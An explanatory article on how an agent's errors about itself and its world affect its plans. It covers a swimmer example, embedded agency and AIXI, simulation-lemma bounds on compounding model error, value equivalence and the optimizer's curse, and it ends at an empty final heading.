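# How an agent's model of its own future can differ from what happens, and what that does to its plans

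## Planning as simulation, and the two ways it can be wrong

Planning means choosing an action by working out beforehand what would follow from it. A chess player plans over a board, a company plans with a budget, and many computer programs now plan with a learned model of the robot or website they operate. In each case the planner simulates its own future. It imagines taking an action, how the world would respond, and what it would do next, and continues until it can compare outcomes. Several fields study planning, including economics, the philosophy of action, reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) and agent foundations, a small field concerned with what rational choice means for a reasoner that is itself part of the world it reasons about.

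A simulated future contains predictions about both the world and the planner. A traveller who plans to catch the 7:10 train to a meeting assumes that the train will leave on time and that he will get out of bed at six. If either assumption fails, he misses the meeting. A better timetable would protect him only against the first failure.

### What a planner simulates

Most formal work treats an agent and its environment as taking turns: the agent takes an action, then receives an observation. The history is the record of the turns so far. Some observations bring a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the agent. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a theory of agents that predict their own behaviour, each side can respond to the whole history. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action after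 each history. The environment, written μ, gives the probability of each observation after a history and an action. Together, π and μ determine the probability of every possible sequence of actions and observations.

A small example, adapted from *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025), has all of these parts. Wyeth credits the original to a contributor who writes as Diffractor. A swimmer stands on one island and wants to reach another. It can stay or jump in, and once in the water it can swim across or let itself sink. Wyeth's swimmer is excellent, so the best plan is obvious, and the only doubt is whether the swimmer can count on itself to carry it out. If the sea may defeat even a willing swimmer, the swimmer can also be wrong about the world. We can measure both mistakes by adding a few numbers to the example.

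Let staying be worth 0.5, reaching the far island 1, and every other outcome 0. After jumping, the swimmer chooses to swim with probability p, which depends on its policy. Swimming reaches the far island with probability q, which depends on the environment. Jumping is therefore worth p × q on average. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, a hundred jumps would produce about 50 sinkings, 5 failed crossings and 45 arrivals, for an average value of 0.45.

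The swimmer does not know p and q, but it has beliefs about them, written p̂ and q̂. Its belief about the sea is its world-model, and its belief about its own later choice is its self-model. A roll-out is one imagined course of events, such as "I jump, I find myself in the water, I swim, I arrive". The swimmer gives this roll-out the probability p̂ × q̂, which is also the predicted value of jumping, because no other roll-out that starts with a jump earns anything. The realized value is p × q. The swimmer jumps when p̂ × q̂ exceeds 0.5.

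Longer plans work in the same way. The simulated probability of a course of events is a product that alternates between the self-model and the world-model:

π̂(a₁) · μ̂(o₁ | a₁) · π̂(a₂ | a₁o₁) · μ̂(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · …

Here a stands for an action, o for an observation, and the upright bar for "given". The value of a policy in an environment, V(π, μ), is the average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … over all the courses of events that the policy and environment can produce together, where r is the reward at each step. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), a rough measure of the horizon, which is the number of steps ahead that the plan counts. This gives 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The swimmer's plan has only two steps, so the arithmetic can leave out discounting, but the horizon still matters, because a swimmer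 that counted only the first step would predict getting wet for no reward and would stay where it was.

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works on learned world-models, separates models that predict one step from models that can simulate. In its scheme, a simulator has to stay usable over many steps, respond sensibly when the actions change, and follow the rules of its domain, such as that solid objects do not pass through one another. The survey keeps the policy outside the world-model, which takes a starting point and a sequence of actions and returns a future. A world-model can therefore predict what would happen if the swimmer swam, but not whether the swimmer will swim. Planners use different rules to supply the actions, and every rule works as a self-model, even if it only assumes that the planner will stick to the plan.

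Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use a single model to predict both the agent's future actions and its future observations. They stress that this model is a belief, and that the actual history comes from the true environment. Since that environment contains the agent, it can alter the agent's program, and then the agent may not take the actions it planned. An agent can also abandon its plan when its program hasn't changed. Suppose the swimmer jumps, finds the water just as it expected, and changes its mind. Decision theorists call this time inconsistency, and Everitt and colleagues attribute it to bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicted its own action. Looking a fixed number of steps ahead is enough to cause it, since new rewards come into view at each step and may change how the agent ranks the same options.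 An agent that counts rewards up to one fixed final date avoids this.

### Four errors, one at a time

Suppose the swimmer is right about one of the two probabilities and wrong about the other. It can overrate or underrate either the sea or itself.

| Error | p | p̂ | q | q̂ | Predicted value of jumping | True value of jumping | Choice | Loss against the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
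| World overrated | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | jumps | 0.1 |
| Self overrated | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | jumps | 0.05 |
| World underrated | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | stays | 0.4 |
| Self underrated | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | stays | 0.4 |

Whether the swimmer overrates the sea or itself, it jumps in expecting 0.9 and gets about half of that. If it has overrated the sea, its best option was to stay, which is worth 0.5. If it has overrated itself, staying would have been slightly better than jumping and then sinking half the time, but it could physically have jumped and swum every time, which is worth 0.9. Its loss is 0.45 compared with that policy, and 0.05 compared with staying. The larger figure is right only if the later choice counts as still up to the swimmer, rather than as a fact about it, like the strength of its arms.

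If the swimmer underrates the jump, it stays, expects 0.5 and gets 0.5. Its prediction for staying was correct, and its only mistake was in its estimate for the jump it never made. It therefore can't discover the mistake through disappointment, and whether it can discover it another way depends on what it gets to observe.

In the table, underrating loses more than overrating only because of the value chosen for staying. If staying were worth 0.8, the two swimmers that jump would lose 0.4 and 0.35, and the two that stay would lose 0.1 each. Some errors lose nothing, because an error changes the decision only when it moves the predicted value of jumping from above the value of staying to below it, or the reverse. For example, a swimmer that puts q at 0.9 when it is really 0.6 will do worse on average than it predicts, but it is still right to jump if it can rely on itself to swim.

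### How much of the gap belongs to each error

Real planners are usually wrong about themselves and about the world at once. A simple identity divides the difference between predicted and realized value into a part for each:

V(π̂, μ̂) − V(π, μ) = [V(π̂, μ̂) − V(π, μ̂)] + [V(π, μ̂) − V(π, μ)]

The left bracket measures the agent's error about itself by replacing its imagined behavior with its real behavior while keeping its model of the world fixed. The right bracket measures the agent's error about the world by keeping the real behavior and replacing the imagined world with the real one. The equation holds however the errors arose, because the middle term, V(π, μ̂), appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels.

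A swimmer might be too optimistic about both itself and the sea, with p̂ = 1 and q̂ = 0.9 when in fact p = 0.5 and q = 0.4. It expects 0.9 from jumping and gets 0.2, a gap of 0.7. Correcting the self-model first lowers the prediction to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so error about itself accounts for 0.45 of the gap and error about the world for the remaining 0.25. Correcting the world-model first lowers the prediction to 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, so error about the world accounts for 0.5 and error about itself for only 0.2. Which error looks larger therefore depends on which model is corrected first.

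The two orders disagree because the errors multiply. A wrong belief about one's willingness to swim matters more in a sea one believes to be easy. In symbols, the gap is

p̂q̂ − pq = (p̂ − p)q + p(q̂ − q) + (p̂ − p)(q̂ − q)

which for this swimmer comes to 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.25. The last term exists only when both beliefs are wrong, and each order of correction hands it to whichever error it removes first. One could split it evenly, which gives 0.325 to the self and 0.375 to the world. That is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. An even split is a convention, though, and no fact about the swimmer or the sea singles it out. If only one model is wrong the joint term is zero and both orders agree, so the single errors in the table raise no such difficulty.

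Errors can also cancel. A swimmer with p̂ = 1 and q̂ = 0.6 predicts 0.6. If the truth is p = 0.75 and q = 0.8, it also gets 0.6 on average, even though both of its beliefs are false. Correcting only its self-model would lower the prediction to 0.45 and keep it on the island, where it would be worse off. An accurate forecast of total reward is therefore weak evidence that either model is correct. The gap between predicted and actual reward is also a poor guide to how much reward a bad decision loses, since swimmers that stay on the island because they underrate their chances get the reward they predicted for staying.

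### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Errors in an agent's model would matter less if a capable agent could have an exact one. The best-known ideal of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI has unlimited computing power. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. As observations come in, it discards the programs that would have produced something different. To choose an action, it averages over the surviving programs' predictions, assumes it will then take the best action available, averages over the next observation, and repeats this up to its planning horizon.

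AIXI can be badly wrong about the world at the start, but its list of hypotheses includes the right one if a computer program could generate the world. In the swimmer example, AIXI may start with a poor q̂, but its p̂ is 1 by construction whenever swimming is the best action. Wyeth notes that AIXI plans its later decisions rather than predicting them. This causes no trouble as long as the agent and the world interact only through actions and observations. Wyeth compares this to playing a video game, where nothing in the game will operate on the player's brain.

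*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to influence, so her brain and the action she will choose are both part of her environment. Emmy is an embedded agent. Such an agent has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

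An agent smaller than its environment can't have a model with a different state for every state of the world. If Emmy's brain has n switches, it can be in 2ⁿ states. A world made up of her brain and one more switch can be in twice as many, so at least two states of that world must correspond to the same brain state, and nothing in her brain can show which of the two is real. Any realistic world has far more than one extra switch. Being inside the environment adds a second difficulty, because a fully detailed picture of the world would have to include Emmy's head, and therefore the picture itself.

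Learning is affected too. Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of learning from evidence, starts with a set of candidate worlds and removes those that the evidence contradicts. Its guarantees generally require the agent to start by giving some positive probability to the process that actually generates its history, a condition called a grain of truth. Demski and Garrabrant argue that Emmy cannot meet this condition because she lacks the room to store even one fully accurate candidate. Unlimited computing power does not remove the problem. AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is missing from the first one's list, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that the first one's predictions may then never converge on the truth.

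Researchers disagree about how much an ideal like AIXI can teach about agents like Emmy. One commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an online essay about how an agent can model a world larger than itself, argues that practical reasoners do not approximate such ideals in any useful sense. A chess champion's moves may resemble the result of polling every chess player and weighting the answers by past success, but the champion does not choose moves that way. Another commenter replies that searching every line of play to the end is also an impossible ideal, yet programs play well by searching a few moves deep and estimating the rest. This is a fair reply where a cut-down version of the ideal procedure exists, but it does not help with an agent's errors about itself, because a cut-down AIXI would still assume that it takes the best action at every later step.

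### The objection that a complete self-copy is possible

An agent can contain a full description of itself, although the argument from size seems to rule this out. Computer scientists have long known of programs that print their own complete text. An English version runs: write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks, "write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks". Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the same instruction. The same piece of text serves as both an order to follow and material to copy, so the description doesn't need an endless series of smaller descriptions inside it.

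The trick rests on a general result, Kleene's recursion theorem, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates. For every computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly like its own transformed version, f(e). If f turns any program x into a program that prints x, then e prints its own code. If f turns x into a procedure for building a machine from the description x, the result is a machine that builds copies of itself, like those the mathematician John von Neumann designed. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses the same theorem to show that any deterministic system capable of universal computation can hold a complete description of itself.

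This refutes the claim that a self-model must be larger than the agent can hold, but it does not refute the counting argument, which is about the state of the world. An agent may have the true rules of its world and of its own program, if those rules are short enough to write down, but it still cannot track every detail of the state of a world larger than itself.

An agent can also have the description without knowing what it will do. Svozil connects this gap with the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. A swimmer with a perfect copy of its own code may have no way to compute whether its deliberations in the water will end in swimming, or end at all. A large enough computer could settle the question for a machine with finite memory, but the swimmer doesn't have that much computing capacity. If it runs its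 own code step by step to find out, it learns its decision no sooner than it would by deciding.

Self-reference can make the difficulty worse. If a swimmer consults its own forecast and does the opposite, it sinks when the forecast is "swim" and swims when it is "sink", so no definite forecast can come true. In Svozil's general form of this construction, one can take any list of self-descriptions and define a behaviour that differs from each description at the point where that description applies to itself, so the behaviour cannot be on the list. Few agents always do the opposite of what they forecast, but many react to what they expect of themselves, which makes the forecast one of the causes of what they do. Even a system that could hold a complete theory of itself would still have to find it, and Svozil adds that no general procedure can infer a system's rules from its behaviour.

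An agent can choose well with an inexact model. To choose between jumping and staying, the swimmer needs to know only whether p × q is above or below 0.5, and many false pairs of beliefs give the right answer. Another comment on *Embedded World-Models* therefore goes too far when it cites the Conant–Ashby theorem from cybernetics, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and concludes that an agent whose model does not match the world will act suboptimally. Chu and colleagues also judge a world-model by the decisions it makes possible. By that measure, a crude model whose errors fall far from the threshold between two choices can be better than a more accurate one whose errors fall close to it.

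## How small errors about the world grow over a plan

The swimmer's plan has two steps, so a wrong belief about the sea can affect it only once. In a longer plan, the planner uses its world-model at every step, and each prediction starts from the situation the last one produced, so errors can build up. If the agent knows its own policy exactly and is wrong only about the world, the gap between predicted and realized value is V(π, μ̂) − V(π, μ).

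Suppose a machine earns its owner 1 unit a day. The owner believes it will run forever, but each day it has a 1% chance of breaking down for good. The owner's forecast for the next day is almost right. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the owner values the machine at 100 when it is worth about 50. The owner makes no decisions while the machine runs, so the whole gap comes from the error in the owner's world-model.

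### Running the model and the world side by side

The classic result on this problem is the simulation lemma, from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They were designing a program that learns an unknown environment by trial and error, and they needed to know when its model would be good enough to plan with. The lemma guarantees that the model's estimate of every policy's value is within ε of the truth if each reward and each transition probability is within about (ε/(N·T·G))² of its true value. Here N is the number of possible situations, T is the number of steps that matter, and G is the largest total reward that T steps can bring. Longer plans therefore need far more data. By their estimate, doubling T multiplies the number of times the program must try each action by at least 16.

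Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the smallest bound that always holds. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any one-step prediction. If the true chance of rain is 30% and the model gives 31%, it has misplaced 1%, so δ = 0.01. The overlap between the model and the world is the sum of the smaller probabilities for each outcome, which here is 30% for rain plus 69% for dry weather, or 99%. This equals 1 − δ.

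Because of the overlap, we can imagine running the model and the environment side by side and drawing their outcomes together, so that they match with probability at least 1 − δ. While they match, both runs are in the same situation and the policy takes the same action in each, so the next outcomes also match with probability at least 1 − δ. After t steps, the runs still agree with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. For δ = 0.01, this bound is 90% after 10 steps, 50% after 69 and 37% after 100.

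Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent knows what reward each situation and action brings. The two runs earn the same reward for as long as they agree. After they part, the worst case is that one earns 1 at every step and the other earns nothing. Counting the first step as t = 0, step t therefore adds at most γᵗ(1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ) to the gap, and the sum over all steps is

|V(π, μ̂) − V(π, μ)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)) = γδ / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ)))

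For δ = 0.01, this gives the following limits, next to those from the older form of the lemma, γδ/(1−γ)².

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Tight bound on the gap | Older bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 909 | 9,990 |

In the last row, the older bound is ten times the largest value any policy could have. Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which allows the model to misplace a further share δ of the total probability at every step, so that after enough steps the misplaced share exceeds 100%.

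Discounting by γ has the same effect on average as ending the plan with probability 1 − γ at each step, so the tight bound reflects the chance that the runs diverge before the plan ends. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, divergence and ending each have a 1% chance per step, so the runs diverge first about half the time, and about half the possible value is at risk. The share at risk from a 1% one-step error is small for a horizon of 10 steps but large for a horizon of 1,000.

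Plans with a fixed number of steps and no discounting follow a similar pattern. With δ = 0.01, the largest possible gap is 0.44 for a 10-step plan, 1.8 for a 20-step plan and 37 for a 100-step plan. Doubling the length of a short plan roughly quadruples this gap, because the runs have twice as many chances to diverge and about twice as many steps to lose reward after they do.

The bound can't be made smaller, because the machine at the start of this section reaches it exactly. It does so because once it breaks, it stays broken. If a mechanic always repaired it the day after it broke, the same 1% error would make a difference of about 1 out of 100 instead of 50. The bound applies only to a policy fixed in advance. A planner that searches many policies for the highest predicted value runs a further risk. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the same lemma to derive a safe horizon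 for that risk.

### Worlds that stretch an error and worlds that absorb it

Checking whether two runs agree exactly is too strict a test when situations vary continuously. A model that places a ball one millimetre from its true position fails the test just as a model that places it a metre away does. If the environment is deterministic, δ is 1 in both cases, and the simulation lemma rules out almost nothing.

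Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, measure distance instead. Their measure is the average distance over which one would have to move the model's probability to turn it into the environment's. Let Δ be the largest error of this kind in a single step, and let K be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two situations. At each step, the old error grows by a factor of at most K, and the model adds a new error of at most Δ. After n steps, the error is therefore at most

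Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

With a one-step error of 1 millimetre and K = 1.2, the error can reach at most 26 millimetres after 10 steps and about 45 metres after 50. With K = 1, the errors only add up, so the limits are 10 and 50 millimetres. With K = 0.8, the error never exceeds 5 millimetres, however long the roll-out. Billiard balls behave like the K = 1.2 case, since a slight change in one collision becomes a larger change in the next. A marble in a bowl behaves like the K = 0.8 case, because it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. Discounting can offset some of the growth in error. If small differences in position make only small differences in reward, the total gap in value stays finite as long as γK is below 1.

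In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) varied the system, the data and the training method, using both simulated and real-world data. They found that the dynamics of the system being modeled had the strongest effect on the size and shape of long-run prediction errors.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, gave four kinds of model ten real steps of a simulated scene and had each predict the next 90. One model, which learned the rate at which objects move and turn, was very accurate over short stretches, but its error then grew exponentially. The researchers suspect this is because it computes each state from the previous one alone. The total error of the other three changed less as the predictions grew longer. In a task with a spinning object, errors shrank with time, probably because the object came to rest and became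 easy to predict.

### Models that run on their own output

Both bounds assume that one-step errors are small in every situation the roll-out reaches. A learned model's accuracy is usually measured only on situations that the real environment produced. In a roll-out, the model's input is its own last prediction, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) shows the effect in a simple video game. A spaceship fires at three targets. Firing a bullet loses the player 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in line with the target's bullseye earns 10 more. The bullseyes slide back and forth, and the model's only input is the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye in the middle is moving. The model can learn everything else perfectly. This limitation seems minor, since a player can score well without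 hitting a bullseye.

However, the model's wrong predictions about the bullseyes produce an image that could never appear in the real game. The model wasn't trained on such images, so its next prediction contains more mistakes. Soon it predicts that the targets themselves are unlikely to last more than a few steps, and a planner that relies on it finds no benefit in shooting. Talvitie compares this model with a second one that makes the same errors on real images but still predicts sensibly from impossible ones. Only the second is useful for planning, although both would score the same on a test of one-step accuracy on real images.

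One way to get the second sort of model is to run the model and the game in parallel, and train the model to predict the game's next image from its own flawed one. In a random world, this training can penalize even a perfect model, for example when the real coin lands heads and the imagined coin lands tails. Talvitie notes that any method that compares sampled roll-outs has this problem. A growing difference between one imagined future and one real future therefore doesn't always mean the model is bad.

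Language models that simulate text environments also drift. *From Word to World* (2025) measured how often action sequences generated in such a model still worked in the real environment. They did so 91% to 96% of the time in three highly structured worlds, but typically less than 80% of the time in WebShop, a simulated online shop whose search results vary widely. One agent's score there rose from 56% to nearly 100% when the model's simulation started from real search results.

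### How quickly current models degrade

The speed of the decline varies a great deal. *WorldProbe* (2026) tested ten video world-models on more than 1,600 roll-outs of up to three minutes. Picture quality and content deteriorated significantly as the roll-outs went on, and objects split, vanished or multiplied, though newer models often declined more slowly. *Nano World Models* (2026) gave a small model four frames of a shooting game and had it generate the next 46. The scene layout and camera movement held up, while details such as the weapon gradually went wrong. In *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising* (2026), a model of how app users respond to rewards for watching advertisements was already much worse after one or two steps, so its designers had it predict only one step at a time.

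Training can slow the decline. In *LIVE*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a video model with an explicit limit on long-run error, and it produced stable video for far longer than any roll-out it had trained on. Another approach is to predict in fewer, longer steps. In *Beyond the Next Step* (2026), a planner had to guide an agent through a door into a second room. When the goal was 100 steps away, the planner succeeded 36% of the time with a model that predicts one step at a time, and 68% with a model that can jump ahead by varying amounts. Some of that difference may be because the second model was given the best of three planners for each task.

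### Which errors change the choice

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a kitchen by a short corridor that takes 20 steps or a long one that takes 60. Both corridors are open, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for a delivery, minus 0.01 for each step. One world-model predicts 990 of the 1,000 pixels in each camera image correctly, but the 10 wrong pixels show the door to the short corridor as closed. A robot that plans with this model takes the long corridor and earns 0.4. A cruder model gets the colour of every wall and floor wrong but shows both doors open, so a robot that plans with it takes the short corridor and earns 0.8.

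Many planners calculate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the average value of the situations that may follow. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls a model value equivalent to the environment, for given sets of policies and value estimates, if this calculation always gives the same result with the model as with the environment. Such a model may predict the wrong situation as long as that situation has the same value as the right one.

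A model can be wrong in many ways without changing the planner's results. In a world with 100 situations and 4 actions, a complete table of transition probabilities contains 39,600 independent numbers. If a planner needs only ten different sets of value estimates, the models that give it the same results as the true model can still vary with up to 36,000 degrees of freedom. As the planner considers more policies and more value estimates, fewer models give the same results, until only the true model is left.

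Most methods train a model to give the observed data the highest probability. Grimm and colleagues prove that the resulting model may not be value equivalent, even when the program could have learned one that is. They also trained both kinds of model on small tasks, such as catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. The models trained for value equivalence led to better policies, especially when the researchers limited the models' complexity. But whether a model is value equivalent depends on its purpose. A model that ignores wall colours suits a delivery robot but is useless to a robot that paints walls, and a designer may not know in advance which value estimates the planner will need.

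Accuracy and usefulness conflict because real models have limited capacity and data, so they must be wrong somewhere. They would not conflict in a perfect model. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a review, notes that in Bayesian theory, learning from single steps provides all the information required for planning.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named and measured this conflict in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of the pole-balancing task and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. Models that predicted data from expert performances more accurately tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when accuracy was measured on data from the whole range of situations. They then altered about 1% of one model's parameters to make it worse for planning without making its predictions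 worse. Its reward fell from 176 to 98, while its accuracy slightly improved. They searched for this model deliberately, so the result shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them.

Ordinary training can produce something similar. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three saved versions of a model whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better when the goal was near, but the two most accurate did worse than random actions when it was farther away. Three versions on one task are too few to establish a rule, but they show that choosing a model by its one-step accuracy can pick the worst one.

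A model's predictions may also look right but ignore the agent's actions, so a planner can't use them to compare actions. *Nano World Models* found this in two versions of its model for an object-pushing task, and both failed completely at planning. For text environments, *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) therefore proposes training a world model so that an agent makes the same choices after reading the model's predictions as it would after reading the real text.

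*DRILL* (2026) measured the effects of roll-out length and training method together on a set of long simulated robot tasks. It compared WMPO, a method whose imagined images have fewer pixel errors, with DRILL-IMG, whose roll-outs better predict progress on the task. The table gives the resulting policies' success rates in per cent.

| Imagined steps | WMPO | DRILL-IMG |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67.4 | 74.4 |
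| 50 | 64.2 | 81.3 |
| 100 | 58.0 | 83.4 |
| 200 | 49.8 | 78.6 |

A longer roll-out covers more of an action's consequences but accumulates more error. With WMPO, the added error outweighed the benefit at every length after the first. With DRILL-IMG, longer roll-outs helped up to about 100 steps. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) likewise found that robot policies improved as imagined roll-outs grew from 10 to 25 to 50 steps. The best length therefore depends on how quickly the model's predictions become wrong in ways that matter to the task, and pixel accuracy can be a poor measure of that.

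## Why planning favours options the model overrates

The simulation lemma covers a policy fixed in advance, but a planner compares many policies and picks the one with the highest forecast. A policy can have the highest forecast because it is good or because the model overrates it, so the chosen policy's forecast tends to be too high. This happens even if the model's forecasts are not too high on average.

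### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Suppose a planner has ten options, each worth 0. Its estimate for each option contains a random error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54, so the planner picks that option, expects about 1.54 and gets 0. Contractors face a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the firm that wins with the lowest bid has often underestimated its costs.

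For n options, the average of the highest estimate is

n ∫ x · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx

which is a special case of a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). Here φ(x) is the relative likelihood that one option has an error of x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the others have smaller errors. The factor n appears because any of the options can be the winner. A stronger search considers more options, so one of them is more likely to have a very large error.

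When all ten options are equally good, the planner loses nothing by picking the one with the highest estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse affects the forecast but need not make the decisions bad. It can lead to bad decisions when the planner knows some options better than others. Suppose the planner also has a familiar option that it knows is worth exactly 1, which is more than any of the ten is worth. It will still choose one of the ten instead if it estimates that any of them is worth more than 1.

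| Uncertain options, each worth 0 | Average of their highest estimate | Chance that the planner picks one of them over the familiar option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.51 | over 99.9% |

Each wrong choice loses 1, so the average loss rises from 0.16 to almost 1 as the search widens. This planner therefore makes worse decisions when it has a better search algorithm.

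A wider search usually finds a better option too, because real options differ in value. Suppose the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 2.18 among ten options and 3.55 among a hundred, and in both cases half of that is real value and half is error. Widening the search therefore raises the chosen option's average true value from 1.09 to 1.77, but the average disappointment grows by the same amount.

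The curse also weakens when the options' true values are far apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values and errors with a standard deviation of 1. With a spacing of 1, the planner picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. With a spacing of 3, it picks the best option 98% of the time and is disappointed by only 0.07. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in its simulation.

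Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the planner already knew about options of that kind. When true values and errors vary equally, the correction halves every estimate. That makes the forecast right on average but doesn't change the ranking. When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction shrinks the noisier ones more, which can change which option the planner chooses. But the planner has to know roughly how large its errors are, and a learned model gives no direct measure of that.

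Plans with several decisions repeat the error at each one. Gelman describes a decision tree in which chance determines the situation, and the decision-maker then picks the better-looking of two options. Averaging over the situations doesn't cancel the errors, because picking the higher estimate raises the forecast in every situation. If the two options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors of standard deviation 1, each decision adds 0.56 to the forecast. Ten such decisions in a row would add 5.6, provided both options always lead to the same next decision, while a single choice among a million options would add less than 5.

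*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a planner for self-driving cars, connects the disappointment to the reward the planner loses by not choosing the best plan. Let e(a) be the predicted value of plan a minus its real value, â the plan the planner chooses, and a\* the best plan. The disappointment is then e(â). The model ranked â at least as high as a\*, so the loss from choosing â can't exceed e(â) − e(a\*). If the model overrates the chosen plan by 0.3 and underrates the best one by 0.1, the planner loses at most 0.4, however wrong the model is about everything else. If the model is right on average about each plan, e(a\*) averages 0, so the average loss is no larger than the average disappointment.

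Learned models differ from these examples in two ways. Similar plans share errors, so a thousand slight variations of one manoeuvre count as far fewer than a thousand independent options. Errors also tend to be largest where the training data are thin, so unfamiliar plans correspond to the uncertain options in the table.

### Models that rank policies in opposite orders

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies the same kind of mistake without assuming that errors are random. It defines model exploitation by the order in which two models rank policies. A world-model μ̂ is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

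V(π, μ) > V(π′, μ) but V(π′, μ̂) > V(π, μ̂)

A planner choosing between these two policies will pick the worse one. The definition does not depend on the size of the forecast errors. An error of 0.01 can put two policies in the wrong order, while a model that doubles the value of every policy is harmless because it leaves their order unchanged.

The paper's main theorem shows that such inversions are almost unavoidable when a planner has a large choice of policies. The theorem applies to worlds with a finite number of situations and actions. The set of policies must contain an open subset, meaning a region in which the planner can slightly raise or lower any action's probability without leaving the region. Neither the model nor the environment may assign every policy the same value, and the two may not rank all policies in the same order. Under these conditions, at least one pair of policies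 is inverted.

The swimmer example shows why. Suppose the swimmer's chance of crossing if it swims is 60% in the environment but 90% in its model. Its policy has two probabilities, x for jumping in and p for swimming once in the water. Staying is worth 0.5, so the policy's value is 0.5(1 − x) + 0.6xp in the environment and 0.5(1 − x) + 0.9xp in the model. We can picture each formula as a landscape where the policy is the position and the value is the height. The gradient at any point gives the direction of steepest climb.

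Wherever the gradients of the real and predicted values point in different directions, some change in policy raises one value and lowers the other. The policies before and after that change are an inverted pair. For example, if the swimmer swims 70% of the time, jumping is worth 0.42 in reality and 0.63 in the model, so jumping more often lowers the real value and raises the predicted one. To avoid inverted pairs, the gradients must point in the same direction everywhere, and all policies then have the same order under both values. The gradients can't agree in direction throughout one small region and differ elsewhere, because each value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines it everywhere.

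The problem remains even if the agent considers only good policies, because the theorem also applies to the set of policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best. For example, a swimmer that jumps 90% of the time and always swims has a true value of 0.590, while one that always jumps and swims 97% of the time has a true value of 0.582. The model ranks them in the opposite order, predicting 0.860 for the first and 0.873 for the second.

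This inversion does little harm. The two policies differ by less than 0.01 in reality, and both landscapes peak where the swimmer always jumps and always swims, so a thorough search would find the right policy despite the model's error. The theorem guarantees that an inverted pair exists, but the inversion may be tiny, and the planner may never have to choose between those two policies. The theorem also doesn't cover a planner with a finite list of options. If the swimmer could only choose between staying and swimming across, this model would not mislead it. For finite lists, the paper proves that the conditions that make a safe approximate reward function possible are not enough to make a safe approximate world-model possible, and it leaves open what conditions would be.

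### How far ahead a planner can safely look

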